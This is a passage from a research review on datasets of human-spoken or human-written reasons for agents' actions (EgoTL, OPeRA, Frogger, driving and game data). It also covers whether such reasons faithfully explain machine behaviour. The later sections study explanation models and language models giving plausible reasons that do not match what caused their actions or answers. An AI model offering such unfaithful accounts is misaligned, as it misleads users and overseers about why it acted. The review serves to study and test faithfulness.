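| Recognising a direction | 29% | 49.5% | 67.3% (InternVL 3 38B) | 68.4% |
| Estimating distance walked | Not applicable | 20.0% | 33.8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 39.5% |

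The first five rows show the share of correct answers. The last row scores each estimate by the share of ten error tolerances it meets, from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent. If someone walks 5 metres and the model answers 4.4, the 12 per cent error falls within eight of the ten tolerances, so the answer scores 80 per cent.

Qwen improved on all six skills and overtook much larger models, although its lead in recognising actions and directions is only about one percentage point. Training nearly doubled Qwen 7B's own distance score. The paper says it nearly doubled the score of the best earlier configuration, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had already reached 33.8 per cent. All the comparison models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

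These results don't separate the effect of spoken reasoning from that of the spatial labels, because Liu and colleagues trained one model on the whole mixture and never left out either kind of data. Practice with measured distances is the obvious explanation for the better distance estimates, and practice with the question format could have improved all the results.

The cluttered scenes may be weaker evidence for the value of speech than they seem. They look like the best evidence because the right answers come from what volunteers said when something was in their way. However, every volunteer had instructions to include an obstacle, so the model may have learned that clearing something away is usually correct. It may also have learned to recognise how the volunteers talked, since the right options came from people and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong ones.

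According to the paper's question template, a model predicting the next action receives the video and the text of the volunteer's spoken reasoning. Asking the same questions without that text would have directly tested how much it helped, but the paper reports no such test.

A second experiment trained COSMOS, a model that generates video, on about 600 clips. The trained and untrained versions each generated a minute of first-person video from the same spoken plans, and the researchers scored how well the pictures matched the text in each ten-second stretch. In the paper's own table, the trained version scored higher in three stretches and lower in the other three, although the paper says that training "consistently increases" this score. The average rose only from 21.9 to 22.1. Image quality improved more clearly, from 0.58 to 0.71, though training on first-person video without speech might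 have done the same.

Zha and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that EgoTL lacks, using reasons written by a model. They trained several versions of a policy on the same trajectories. A version that predicted actions in words, without reasons, scored 16.4 per cent. Adding reasons about motion raised this to 38.3 per cent. Adding only the current subtask, the positions of visible objects and a predicted path lowered the original score to 5.3 per cent. The version with both the motion reasons and these other labels scored 14.4 per cent. Extra labels can evidently lower performance as well as raise it, so some parts of EgoTL's mixture may not have contributed to its improvement.

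### How much of the speech is scripted

EgoTL calls its method thinking aloud, but much of the speech follows a script. People walking through a home don't normally say "I am turning left," and according to Ericsson and Simon's theory, having to say it may change their thinking (reactivity). The volunteers had also rehearsed speaking in complete sentences, which probably removed many of the hesitations and half-formed ideas that help ordinary think-aloud speech show how people think.

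The obstacle is the most artificial part of the recording. In the paper's example, a volunteer who is supposed to fetch milk may put a bag in front of the fridge, then announce that she will move it. She presumably knew about the bag when she left it out of her plan, so the change of plan is staged. A model can learn from the recording how to clear a path, but not how people notice a real obstacle or what they consider before they respond.

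Because EgoTL's speakers give their reasons before acting, they can't use the outcome to improve them. This order mostly keeps hindsight out, whereas NVIDIA's annotators needed detailed rules to keep it out of their driving labels. The set phrases also let the researchers label clips from the transcript without having someone interpret the video. Planting an obstacle provides examples of changed plans, which might otherwise be rare in a few hundred short recordings of ordinary chores.

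This trade-off is reasonable for teaching a household assistant what to do next, but less suitable for learning why people act as they do. Anyone who wants to check how much of the speech consists of reasons may have to wait for more data, because the folder names on the public page for *EgoTL-DATA* suggest that the folders contain only episodes 0 to 20.

### OPeRA: asking shoppers at random

Wang and colleagues, including Upol Ehsan, first author of the Frogger papers, interfered much less with the people they recorded for OPeRA. They recruited 84 Amazon customers in the United States and asked them to shop as usual for four weeks, and 51 contributed at least one session. A browser plug-in recorded each shopper's actions and the contents of the page. After certain kinds of action, it had an 8 per cent chance of opening a box with a question.

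The plug-in's question depended on what the shopper had just done. A shopper who had clicked to buy something might be asked, "You clicked on the 'buy now' button. Why did you do that?" One who had scrolled was asked what she was looking for, and one who had returned to a browser tab was asked why she had left and come back.

Unlike the Frogger players and EgoTL's volunteers, OPeRA's shoppers usually shopped without interruption and couldn't predict which action would prompt a question, so they had less reason to browse in a way that was easy to justify. But the question came after the click, so a shopper who had clicked without much thought could still make up a sensible answer.

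Interrupting shoppers so seldom produced a very sparse dataset, with only 604 reasons for 28,904 actions. If every action could have triggered the box, an 8 per cent chance would have produced about 2,300 questions. Wang and colleagues don't report how many appeared, so we can't tell how many shoppers closed the box without answering. They also made a smaller version by removing scrolling, page navigation and other material. It has 5,856 actions and 207 reasons, or one reason for every 28 actions.

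Payment may have affected both columns of the data. Participants received $5 for each week in which they completed a purchase session and gave at least two reasons. Someone who qualified every week could have stopped after eight reasons, but shoppers gave about 12 on average.

### Whether the reasons help predict the next click

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could predict a shopper's next action from the current page and the shopper's earlier actions. A prediction counted as correct only if it gave the exact button or search text. The test used 902 actions by 15 shoppers. The researchers first removed the shoppers' personal profiles and then the reasons, so neither column below includes the profiles.

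| Model | With earlier reasons | Without earlier reasons | Change in correct predictions without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.1% | 21.3% | 7 fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 2 more |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 10.1% | 6 fewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 8.8% | 4 more |

Without the reasons, two models did slightly worse and two did slightly better. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that removing the reasons hurts most models on most measures, especially predicting whether a session will end in a purchase. On purchase prediction, GPT-4.1's score fell from 58.5 to 51.2 and DeepSeek-R1's fell by about one point, while Claude's stayed the same and Llama's rose by about one point.

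At the dataset's average rate, the test sessions would contain only about 35 reasons for the models to use. The experiment therefore shows that an occasional reason makes little difference to predicting the next click, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of giving a reason at every step.

To train a model on OPeRA, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) needed reasons that the dataset lacked. In *Customer-R1*, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the missing ones from the page and the shopper's action. More than 96 per cent of the reasons were therefore synthetic. These synthetic reasons also carry the risk that Qin and colleagues described for UI-TARS, because Claude was given the action it had to justify.

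| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Profile and reasons | Reasons only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| On recorded actions | 35.1% | 35.4% | 32.0% |
| On recorded actions, then with rewards for correct predictions | 39.6% | 37.8% | 34.2% |

These figures show the share of next actions the model predicted exactly. The paper's wording suggests that the version without reasons also lacked the profile, so the last two columns give the fairest comparison. On that reading, the reasons added three to four percentage points. But before the training with rewards, the reasons made the model worse at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. It scored 61.0 with reasons alone and 71.4 with neither reasons nor profile. *Customer-R1* says that removing the reasons does harm in every setting, which is true for exact actions but not for purchase predictions.

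*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* found a similar benefit in its much larger set of Amazon logs, where all the reasons were synthetic. The reasons raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 16.7 to 17.3 per cent and a smaller Llama model's from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent. Claude wrote them, and the researchers used recordings of some real customers thinking aloud only as examples for it to follow. They say the synthetic reasons are meant to improve predictions, not to reproduce what shoppers thought, and recommend training on real think-aloud data for studying why someone acts.

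Synthetic reasons can miss why shoppers leave without buying anything. The smaller version of OPeRA has 208 sessions that end this way, but it lacks the shoppers' own reasons for leaving because the plug-in has no question for closing the browser. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trained models on private shopping data and repeated the experiment on OPeRA, prompts the language model with the explanation that ending a session means the customer "didn't find any desired product", so a shopper who left because dinner was ready would get the same explanation.

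## Crowd, expert and live collection compared

OPeRA's shoppers explained their own clicks, while BDD-X's crowd workers explained a stranger's driving. Neither group were experts, but only the shoppers could know the intentions behind the actions they explained. The table therefore separates who gave the reasons from whether they had performed the actions themselves and when they explained them.

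| Project | Who gives the reason | Did they act? | When | What the reason is attached to | Amount | What it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger (2019) | Crowd workers | Yes | At a pause after each move | One move | Over 2,000 reasons | An explanation model |
| BDD-X | Crowd workers | No | Afterwards | A marked stretch of video | Over 26,000 reasons | An explanation model linked to a driving network |
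| LINGO-1 | Expert drivers | Yes | While driving | Video and driving recorded at the same time | Not announced | A model that comments on driving |
| Chain of Causation | Mostly language models, some trained annotators | No | Afterwards | One driving decision | 700,000 video segments | A driving model that writes reasons |
| Lumine | Experienced players | No | Afterwards | A decision point in the game | 15,000 thoughts | A game-playing agent |
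| Game-TARS | Expert and novice players | Yes | While playing | The later action that fits best | 500 games, number of thoughts not given | A game-playing agent |
| ARC-AGI-3 recordings | Players recruited online | Yes | While playing | A time in the recording | 144 trajectories | Nothing so far, used to study players |
| EgoTL | Volunteers | Yes | Just before each movement | A short video clip | 400 episodes | A vision-language model and a video generator |
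| OPeRA | Online shoppers | Yes | After an occasional action | One action | 604 reasons | Models that predict shoppers' actions |
| Amazon shopping logs | A language model | No | Afterwards | One action | 230,965 actions | Models that predict shoppers' actions |
| Thought Cloning | A rule-based program | Yes | At each step | One step | 1 million trajectories | An agent in a grid world |

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

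Anyone collecting reasons from people has three separate choices to make: whether to use crowd workers or experts, whether to ask the person who acted or an observer, and whether to ask during the task or afterwards. People can easily mistake these for a single choice between crowd workers captioning old recordings and experts talking live.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of written explanations. Of the 27 entries in its list of datasets with free-text explanations, only Frogger and BDD-X concern an agent's actions. The list gives the collection method for both as "crowd".

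The Frogger data was both crowdsourced and live. Ehsan and colleagues recruited their 60 players through a crowd-work service, and players explained each of their own moves before making the next one. Only the final review, when players could change their wording, happened afterwards.

Who explains an action and when they are asked affect different parts of the explanation. A driving instructor would probably give a better account than a BDD-X crowd worker of who had priority at a junction. She still couldn't say why the car stopped beside the parked cars, because she doesn't know the driver's plans either. The driver does know, but may have forgotten if a researcher waits a week to ask her.

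Other combinations exist. EPIC-KITCHENS participants filmed themselves in their kitchens and narrated their actions afterwards, while StarCraft commentators are experts who describe other people's play as it happens. Explanations collected "during" a task also differ in timing. EgoTL's volunteers spoke before they moved, whereas Frogger players and OPeRA's shoppers gave their reasons just after acting, when they had already seen the immediate result.

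LINGO-1 differs from BDD-X in the explainers' expertise, their knowledge of the driver's plans and the timing of their explanations. If LINGO-1's explanations were better, we couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible. None of the projects in the table reports a test that changed one of them and kept the other two the same.

### How many reasons people produce in an hour

Frogger's published figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly people can produce live reasons. Sixty sessions of 36 minutes add up to 36 hours, so the rate was about

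$$\frac{2{,}000\ \text{pairs}}{36\ \text{hours}} \approx 56\ \text{pairs per hour}$$

*Game-TARS* required players to voice at least three key moments per minute, or 180 an hour. Both hourly rates are calculated from the published figures, as neither paper gives one.

The Frogger and Game-TARS figures measure different things, so they don't show that the Game-TARS method is three times as fast. The Frogger figure counts finished pairs, some of them copies made with the "redo" button, and includes the time players spent on the tutorial, the pauses and the final review. The Game-TARS figure is a minimum that players were told to meet while playing, and it excludes any time spent on training and setting up the recording. The paper doesn't report how many thoughts players voiced or how many remained after cleaning.

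The datasets also differ in how much behaviour each reason covers. Frogger players explained every hop, whereas Game-TARS players voiced three thoughts a minute, with hundreds of actions between one thought and the next. We can't estimate the total number of spoken thoughts by multiplying this rate by the 20,000 hours of play in the main training stage, because those hours include play without speech.

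After-the-fact annotation can look even faster when measured by the length of the recording. Lumine works out to about 1,000 thoughts per hour of play, and BDD-X to about 340 reasons per hour of video. These rates leave out the annotators' time, and a worker who keeps pausing and rewinding a 40-second clip may need several minutes to annotate it. A fair comparison would divide the number of usable reasons by everyone's paid hours, including those of the people who check the data, but the projects don't publish enough information to do this.

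### Lessons from datasets of written explanations

Most of the datasets in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review explain labels on text or images, but several of their lessons apply to agents.

Annotation artifacts are patterns that come from how people produced the data and have little to do with the task. In CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for common-sense questions, the misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different examples. Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single annotator was probably responsible. A model trained on this data could learn to give the same explanation for unrelated questions.

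Having few annotators makes this worse. The review cites earlier research in which models picked up annotators' personal habits from datasets with only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples. Workers on e-SNLI fall within that range, with an average of 860 explanations each, while Frogger players are below it, with about 33 reasons each. Expert datasets are more at risk because experts are harder to find. Lumine would have needed 150 experienced players to keep the average at 100 thoughts per person.

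Repeated wording in explanations isn't always a fault. The e-SNLI researchers used a list of 56 templates to find and reject uninformative explanations, but the finished data still largely followed 28 patterns. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that some tasks naturally lead to such patterns. They recommend running a pilot study to see how people explain the task in their own way, then building any useful structure into the collection form. For example, "The car stops because the light is red" follows a template but is a perfectly acceptable explanation. A driving project could provide separate boxes for the decision and the cause, and a free-text box for situations that don't fit.

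The review recommends two stages for quality control. In what it calls "collect and judge", one group of workers or a program produces explanations and other workers rate them. In "collect and edit", the second group also corrects them. The review cites a trial in which annotators who edited existing sentences for a language-understanding dataset introduced fewer artifacts than those who wrote new ones. This is only indirect support, because the sentences were not explanations. The rejected or unedited drafts can also be useful as examples of poor explanations for a model to learn from.

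Editing is riskier when the draft is someone's live speech. An editor could have corrected "law" to "log" throughout the Frogger data, but couldn't have known whether a player was actually waiting for the log. Rewriting the reason to suit the move turns a rationale collected live into an observer's guess. It seems safer to have editors fix only transcription errors and send questions about meaning back to the speaker, ideally on the same day.

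Wiegreffe and Marasović also recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person where possible. An annotator who doubts someone else's label can offer only an explanation that is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". If a project has to use different people, it should at least ask the explainer whether she agrees with the label. For an agent, the equivalent would be to ask the observer whether the action makes sense to her, and to let her answer that she can't tell. NVIDIA's "UNOBSERVED" option partly serves this purpose.

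The clear advantage of observers is that many of them can explain the same action, whereas only the driver can report what he or she was thinking. Ten observers could each suggest why a driver might have braked, and their answers would show the range of reasons people find plausible. The review advises collecting several explanations per example because more than one can be reasonable, and a model being tested shouldn't be penalized for giving a different good answer.

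### Newer evidence on crowd and expert writers

More recent studies compare different kinds of author directly, though they too use text tasks. In *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), four general contractors and three language-assessment professionals answered multiple-choice questions and explained their answers. Two human evaluators and GPT-4o then checked a sample of these explanations, along with others written by language models, against a list of qualities.

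Few explanations were judged to be bad. Among those, the contractors' tended to be incoherent, the professionals' ungrammatical and the language models' too long. There were only seven human writers, so one or two of them could have produced much of this pattern. The professionals also worked only on reading comprehension and essay scoring, while the contractors did those tasks and two others. The study therefore doesn't show that either group explains better, but it suggests that a project should check for different faults in each. The checklist deliberately leaves out fidelity, so a well-written false reason could pass.

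*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared an expert, students, crowd workers and a language model at labelling opinions in text. The expert's annotations were the best, but the expert had so little time that the researchers had to drop part of the planned expert work. With only one expert, they couldn't measure how well experts agree with each other. Explaining an action is harder than choosing a label, so the shortage of expert time would probably be worse for explanations.

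It is unclear whether a language model could solve this shortage. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) trained a model to point out signs that a text is AI-generated. Its comments beat those of human experts in 72.3 per cent of comparisons on 200 documents, but the judges were five other language models. The model's comments also averaged 444 characters, against 357 for the experts'. Since excessive length was the main fault of model-written explanations in *Rubrik's Cube*, human judges might well have decided differently.

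Model-written explanations also tend to be more alike than human ones. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) found that human explanations of how two sentences relate varied more than a model's in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. One person then checked 1,581 of the model's explanations, and those she rejected were more varied than those she approved. This is only one person's judgement, but it suggests quality checks can make a dataset less diverse.

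Strict recruitment can have a similar effect. *ACORN* (2024) collected 3,000 explanations of common-sense questions. Crowd workers could apply only if they lived in Great Britain or the United States and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. Each applicant wrote three trial explanations, which the researchers used to hand-pick 397 people. This gave them a fairly large pool of careful writers.

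The *ACORN* instructions would also suit agents. Workers had to explain the key difference between two options and how it made one of them correct. A Frogger player could similarly explain, for example, why she hopped left instead of waiting. In 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of no dataset with free-text explanations of this kind.

### What experts leave out

Experts know more about a task, but they may not mention the parts they do automatically. Medical educators have measured these omissions with cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods. Typically, an analyst goes through the procedure with an expert and asks in detail what she does, when she does it and how she decides.

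Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed them and used the interviews to make checklists of essential steps and decisions.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions described |
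|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Three expert surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, described their own actions while performing the task. Even the most thorough of them left out half of the "how to" steps and 57 per cent of the decisions.

These percentages probably overstate the gap. The checklist of decisions includes which kind of wire loop to use for removing tissue, but that choice doesn't arise with every patient, so a surgeon who didn't mention it may not have had to make it. The checklists also came from the same three surgeons and a single analyst, with no independent standard to compare them to.

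A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), examined how three experts taught an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a standard list of steps. On average, the teachers had omitted 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions, though the list had only five decisions. In interviews, experts described 44 per cent of all the steps without prompting and 66 per cent when asked detailed questions, so about a third were still missing.

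Having the tools at hand may also help. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged leg artery. Four surgeons who described the procedure from memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. Five others, who had instruments and visual aids in front of them, described the steps more completely. A full task analysis did better than either, but it involved only one surgeon, so some of the difference could be due to that surgeon.

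The missing steps seem to matter to learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, taught the airway operation to 26 medical students and junior surgeons. Those who learned from a fuller description, based on interviews with six experts, scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, while the others scored 15.14. The added steps may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups had different instructors and the higher-scoring group also had a printed guide during practice.

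These studies suggest that an expert-written dataset will have gaps where the expert's skill is greatest. An experienced Genshin Impact player may write about choosing a route and never mention how she decides when to dodge. A model trained on her reasons would produce few explanations of dodging, and readers might assume that dodging involved no decision.

Prompting can fill some of the gaps. Before collecting any reasons, a project could interview several experts and list the decisions the task involves. Its software or annotators could then ask about those decisions when they come up. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that a full analysis takes 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. At that rate, analysing all 15 hours of Lumine's footage would take 450 to 525 hours, so analysing one or two typical hours would be more realistic.

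Prompted answers don't always show what a person was thinking during the task. A surgeon can correctly explain when to change instruments without having thought about it during the filmed operation. Her explanation is still useful for cognitive task analysis, which aims to find out what a learner needs to know, but a dataset of what people were thinking should mark it as prompted.

### Choosing a method for two projects

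For a model that explains how ordinary people play a slow, turn-based strategy game, the best source would be ordinary players explaining their own moves during pauses, because the game can be paused and the players know what they intended. At the rate of the Frogger study, collecting 5,000 reasons would take about 90 hours of participants' time. With 150 players, each would contribute about 33 reasons, which limits the influence of any one player's habits.

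The software should ask an open question, such as "What were you thinking just before that move?", rather than ask players to justify the move. As in OPeRA, the question could appear at random, perhaps after one turn in four, although the group would then need more hours of play. A silent comparison group would show whether the questions still changed how people played.

Suppose a player moves her archer back two squares. An expert watching the recording might write that she is protecting it from cavalry, which would be good strategy. The player says she thought archers could only shoot from hills. Her reason is based on a mistake about the rules, but a model of ordinary play needs examples like it. If the group wanted to train a strong agent instead, it should recruit skilled players and use expert interviews to find the decisions those players forget to mention.

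A company might want a model to tell passengers why a car has braked or changed lanes, using only the car's cameras and planned route. Drivers can't pause to answer questions and may go quiet at the difficult moments, so most of the data should come from trained observers working afterwards. They should follow rules like NVIDIA's, so that the reasons they give mention only information available to the model.

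The company should also ask the drivers about a small sample of these decisions. Drivers could mention their plans aloud when traffic is light. At the next safe stop after a driver brakes suddenly, a researcher could play back the few seconds before the braking and ask what the driver was thinking. If the observer wrote "cyclist ahead" and the driver says she thought a van door was about to open, the dataset should keep both reasons and record who gave each. With a few hundred such pairs, the company could measure how often observers guess correctly, which was not possible with BDD-X.

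## Whether a person's reasons can explain a machine's action

The main objection to explanation models such as the Frogger network, which learn from people's reasons, is that a person's reason may have nothing to do with what caused the machine's action. A company can check an observer's guess about why a driver braked by asking the driver, but it can't check a guess about a driving system this way.

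### The objection, premise by premise

1. The training data records why people acted, or at least why they said they did.
2. An agent can take the same action in the same situation from a different cause.
3. The explanation model receives the situation and the action, but nothing about the cause.
4. It therefore produces the human reason whether or not that reason applies to the agent, and readers tend to believe it because it sounds like something a person would say.

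People can be wrong about their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were, so the data in the first premise contains errors. Removing those errors wouldn't answer the objection, because even a perfectly accurate record of why players hop left would describe the players rather than the machine.

The second premise is stronger for some agents than for others. The Frogger agent learned by trial and error, so there is no particular reason to expect its actions to have the same causes as a player's. Kim and colleagues' driving network learned to imitate human drivers, which makes shared causes more likely. But an imitator can also learn to respond to something that merely accompanies the human reason. For example, it might brake because it sees brake lights, while the driver brakes because the gap is closing. The strength of the premise also depends on the situation. If a truck is about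 to enter the frog's square, the truck is probably why any competent player, human or machine, moves.

The third premise is true of the Frogger network but not of every explainer. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour, and Belouadah and colleagues supplied estimates of which features influenced each choice.

The objection is right that a model trained on people's reasons can give plausible but wrong explanations of an agent's actions. How often it does so depends on how often the agent's actions have the same causes as people's, and the dataset contains no information about that.

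### Uses that don't need the true cause

Ehsan and colleagues reply that non-experts can follow such reasons, and that people already communicate well by giving each other plausible motives.

A made-up reason is more likely to mislead when it explains a Q-learning agent's action than when it explains a person's, so the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. When a friend makes up a reason for leaving a party early, the listener can still predict her behavior fairly well because the two of them want and dislike similar things, but nobody can rely on that similarity to predict a Q-learning agent.

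Whether the reply works depends on what the listener would do differently if the reason turned out to be false.

| Use | Is a plausible reason enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A companion in a video game comments on its moves | Yes | The player wants a believable character |
| A beginner learns Frogger from the sentences | Mostly | The advice is good if hopping left really does help a player reach the log |
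| A passenger wants to know whether a sudden stop was a fault | No | A false reason could hide the fault |
| An engineer repairs a robot | No | The repair has to address the actual cause |
| An investigator works out why a car crashed | No | The finding may decide who is responsible |

Ehsan and colleagues also write that rationales "still provide insights about why an agent made a decision", which is a bigger claim than their reply supports.

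### Taking the log away

In a game, researchers can test a reason by changing one thing on the board and running the agent again. Suppose the frog sits on a log, with another log nearby, up and to the left. The agent hops left, and the explanation model generates the reason that it moved left to jump onto the next log. To test this, a researcher reloads the saved board, deletes only the next log and lets the agent choose again.

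| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent still hops left | The move didn't require the log, so the sentence is at best incomplete | The log may have added to a preference that had other causes too |
| The agent makes a different move | The move depended on the log being there | The log may have mattered in some other way, or the agent may never have learned what to do on the new board |

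If the agent still hops left, its Q values can show whether the log had any influence. Suppose it values left at 7 and up at 4 when the log is there, and left at 5 and up at 4 when it isn't. It hops left both times, but the log accounts for two of the three points between the two moves.

If the agent makes a different move without the log, the researcher needs a control. A simple Q-learning agent stores a separate value for each action in each situation, so it may never have met this board without the log, and its choice would then be more or less arbitrary. As a control, the researcher could delete a log that the sentence doesn't mention. If the agent changes its move just as often, the log in the sentence matters no more than the other one. The researcher could also put the log from the sentence on the right. An agent that moves to catch that log should then tend to hop right.

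Even if the move depended on the log, reaching the log may not have been its purpose. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose hopping up were also guaranteed to put the frog on the log. If up were then as good as left, the agent had moved left to reach the log. If left were still better, the move had some further benefit, such as getting away from the edge of the screen. This is difficult to test because a Q-learning agent would first have to learn the altered game, which could change its other preferences.

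The test is unnecessary if a complete-view sentence gives a log outside the agent's 7 by 7 window as the reason, because the agent could not have seen that log. The test is impossible for the five moves that people rated in the Frogger study, because human players made those moves.

### Predicting a model's other answers

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) similarly tested language models by changing the question. They measured counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation of one answer lets a person predict the model's answers to related questions.

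In their example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gives the opposite one. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. Annotators then decided which answer the explanation implied, or that it implied none. The main score is the share of predictions that turned out to be right:

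$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the reader's prediction for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the prediction matches the answer and 0 otherwise.

On yes-or-no questions, precision was between 77 and 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chen and colleagues consider this low, since random guessing would be right about half the time. The explanations did contain information, though, because precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent when the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen.

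Precision barely correlated with plausibility (0.012 by one measure and 0.021 by another). Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the result. Each comparison involved only four explanations of the same question, which limits what any single question can show, but the average is close to zero. Plausibility ratings like those in the Frogger study therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness.

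GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and they were answering questions, not acting in an environment, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Predicting a model's answers is also not quite the same as knowing what caused them. As Chen and colleagues point out, a printout of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help a person predict anything. GPT-4's thought about pork may likewise have produced its first answer but played no part in the second.

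### Comparing the causes of an answer and its explanation

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, looked for faithfulness inside the model. They estimated how much each word of a question influenced the model's answer, and how much it influenced the explanation the model wrote afterwards. They then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i - s_i)^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

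Here $m$ is the number of words, and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of word $i$ for the answer and the explanation. A score of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship.

In an invented Frogger example, the agent's move depends most on the edge of the screen, then on the frog's own log, the next log and the number of lives. Its explanation depends most on the next log, then on the frog's own log, the edge and the lives. The edge and the next log each differ by two ranks, so the squared differences sum to 8 and $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.2$.

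Admoni and colleagues collected over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models. For the larger model on common-sense questions, the average correlation was 0.18 when they estimated influence by blanking out words and 0.42 when they used the network's gradients. Three annotators rated 80 explanations from across the study, and those from the original models averaged 2.92 out of 3 for plausibility. Explanations can therefore be highly plausible but only loosely related to what drove the answer.

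The researchers then tried to close the gap through training. They had the model write five explanations for each question and trained it to prefer the one that best matched the answer's causes over the one that matched worst. On the common-sense questions, this raised the larger model's average from 0.182 to 0.206. Training on the best explanations alone lowered it to 0.107. This should concern dataset builders, because most explanation datasets contain only examples to imitate, but the comparison covers only one model and one set of questions.

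A more serious problem is that the two ways of estimating influence rarely agree about which explanation is best. They picked the same one of the five about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings would produce about the same figures on average, though Admoni and colleagues call the result moderate agreement. Training with one method also did little to improve scores on the other. Until researchers know which method to trust, they can't use these scores to tell which of two explanations is more faithful.

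Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, connects this work to agents that learn by trial and error. In a related project, a language model summarises an agent's overall strategy, and users strongly preferred these summaries to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. Admoni writes that such explanations become harder to check for faithfulness as they become more abstract and fluent. The alignment scores so far come from language models answering questions, not from agents choosing actions.

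### Recording what an agent expects while it learns

Researchers can draw an explanation from the agent's own learning instead of from people's reasons. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) try to explain an action by the outcome the agent expects from it. They argue that nobody can reliably recover this expected outcome from an already trained Q-learning agent if the task has more than one optimal policy.

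The proof uses a small example. From the starting point, an agent can go up or down. Either way, its next move can earn 2 points or 1. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, and so is the starting position. Because a Q value gives only the expected total, it doesn't show which route the agent expects to take.

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the separate items during training. Alongside its Q values, the agent keeps a belief map, $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, which estimates how often it will visit each situation and take each action there after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Each step of training updates the map:

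$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later events, $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ counts the current visit, and $a^*$ is the action the agent values most in the next situation. Q-learning uses the same update with rewards in place of visits. If the map and the Q values both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q value.

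Suppose the map for hopping left contains 0.8 visits to the landing spot, worth 10 points each, and 0.2 visits to the water, worth −5 each. The Q value is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$. The explanation "It expects to land safely four times in five" describes the 0.8 in the calculation that determined the move.

The maps can expose a fault that a human-sounding reason would probably hide. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience. Its map showed that it overestimated the risk of going bust on another card, which made it stop too early. A model trained on good players' reasons would have generated a sensible explanation for stopping.

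The method has to run during training, and its maps are guaranteed to match the Q values exactly only when the agent stores those values in a table, not when it uses a deep network. The maps work best for small problems, and someone still has to turn these pictures into words. An agent can also expect something without intending it. For example, the map would include a log that the frog happens to pass on its way to the landing spot.

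The impossibility result is also limited to what an agent learned to expect. Anyone with a copy of the game can still run a trained agent forward and see where it goes. But Yau and colleagues distinguish what an agent does from what it learned to expect, and the two differed in their pole-balancing experiment.

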